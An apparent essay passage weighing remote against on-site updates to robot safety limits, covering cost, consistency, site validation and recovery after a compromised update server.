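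Remote changes can also be more consistent than manual ones. If technicians enter a value by hand on 1,000 robots and make a mistake on one in 200, five robots will have the wrong setting, and nobody will know which ones. A maker that sends a single file can have several people check it, test it for a week and then confirm that every robot has the same values. An error in that file would affect the whole fleet, but the maker can check one file far more thoroughly than it could check each of 1,000 manual entries.

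At €800 each, visits to 200 sites cost €160,000. This expense affects safety because owners who have to pay may postpone the change or never make it, just as some may never have changed the default password on MiR's older robots. Operators may also set up their own remote connections, which can be less secure than a well-designed fleet channel.

The main reply is that risks differ between sites, so a value that is consistent across the fleet can be wrong for some of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for robots, makes a similar point about updates in general. Safety claims apply to a particular control policy, robot body and set of operating conditions, so somebody has to identify which checks to repeat for each update. When the safety limits themselves change, those checks include validation at the site, so someone still has to visit, and sending the file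 remotely saves only a few minutes of loading.

The reply is a strong argument against remote widening but a much weaker one against urgent tightening. A site that wants a faster robot can usually wait for a technician, losing production in the meantime. But if the maker knows that a protective field is too short, an untested longer one is probably safer for most robots than leaving the old one in place until somebody can visit. The exceptions are robots whose loads or surroundings make sudden stops dangerous, and the maker may not know which those are. It could ask sites to record in advance which robots are affected, or have the robots stop and wait for a person instead of continuing with the new settings.

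A fleet channel does not eliminate site visits. If an intruder takes over a Director, Uptane advises the maker to consider bringing in every vehicle for a safety inspection and new keys. A robot maker in the same position might have to visit all 200 sites at short notice, with the robots idle until a technician arrives.

Makers can keep many of the benefits of remote updates without activating wider limits remotely. The update channel can deliver one carefully checked file to every site, where a technician reviews the changes, activates them and runs the tests. Remote activation is easiest to justify for a fleet of identical fenced cells doing the same job, because a test on one robot provides good evidence about the others. Even in such a fleet, force limits on most ABB arms need individual calibration, and a fence that was intact at installation may since have lost a panel.
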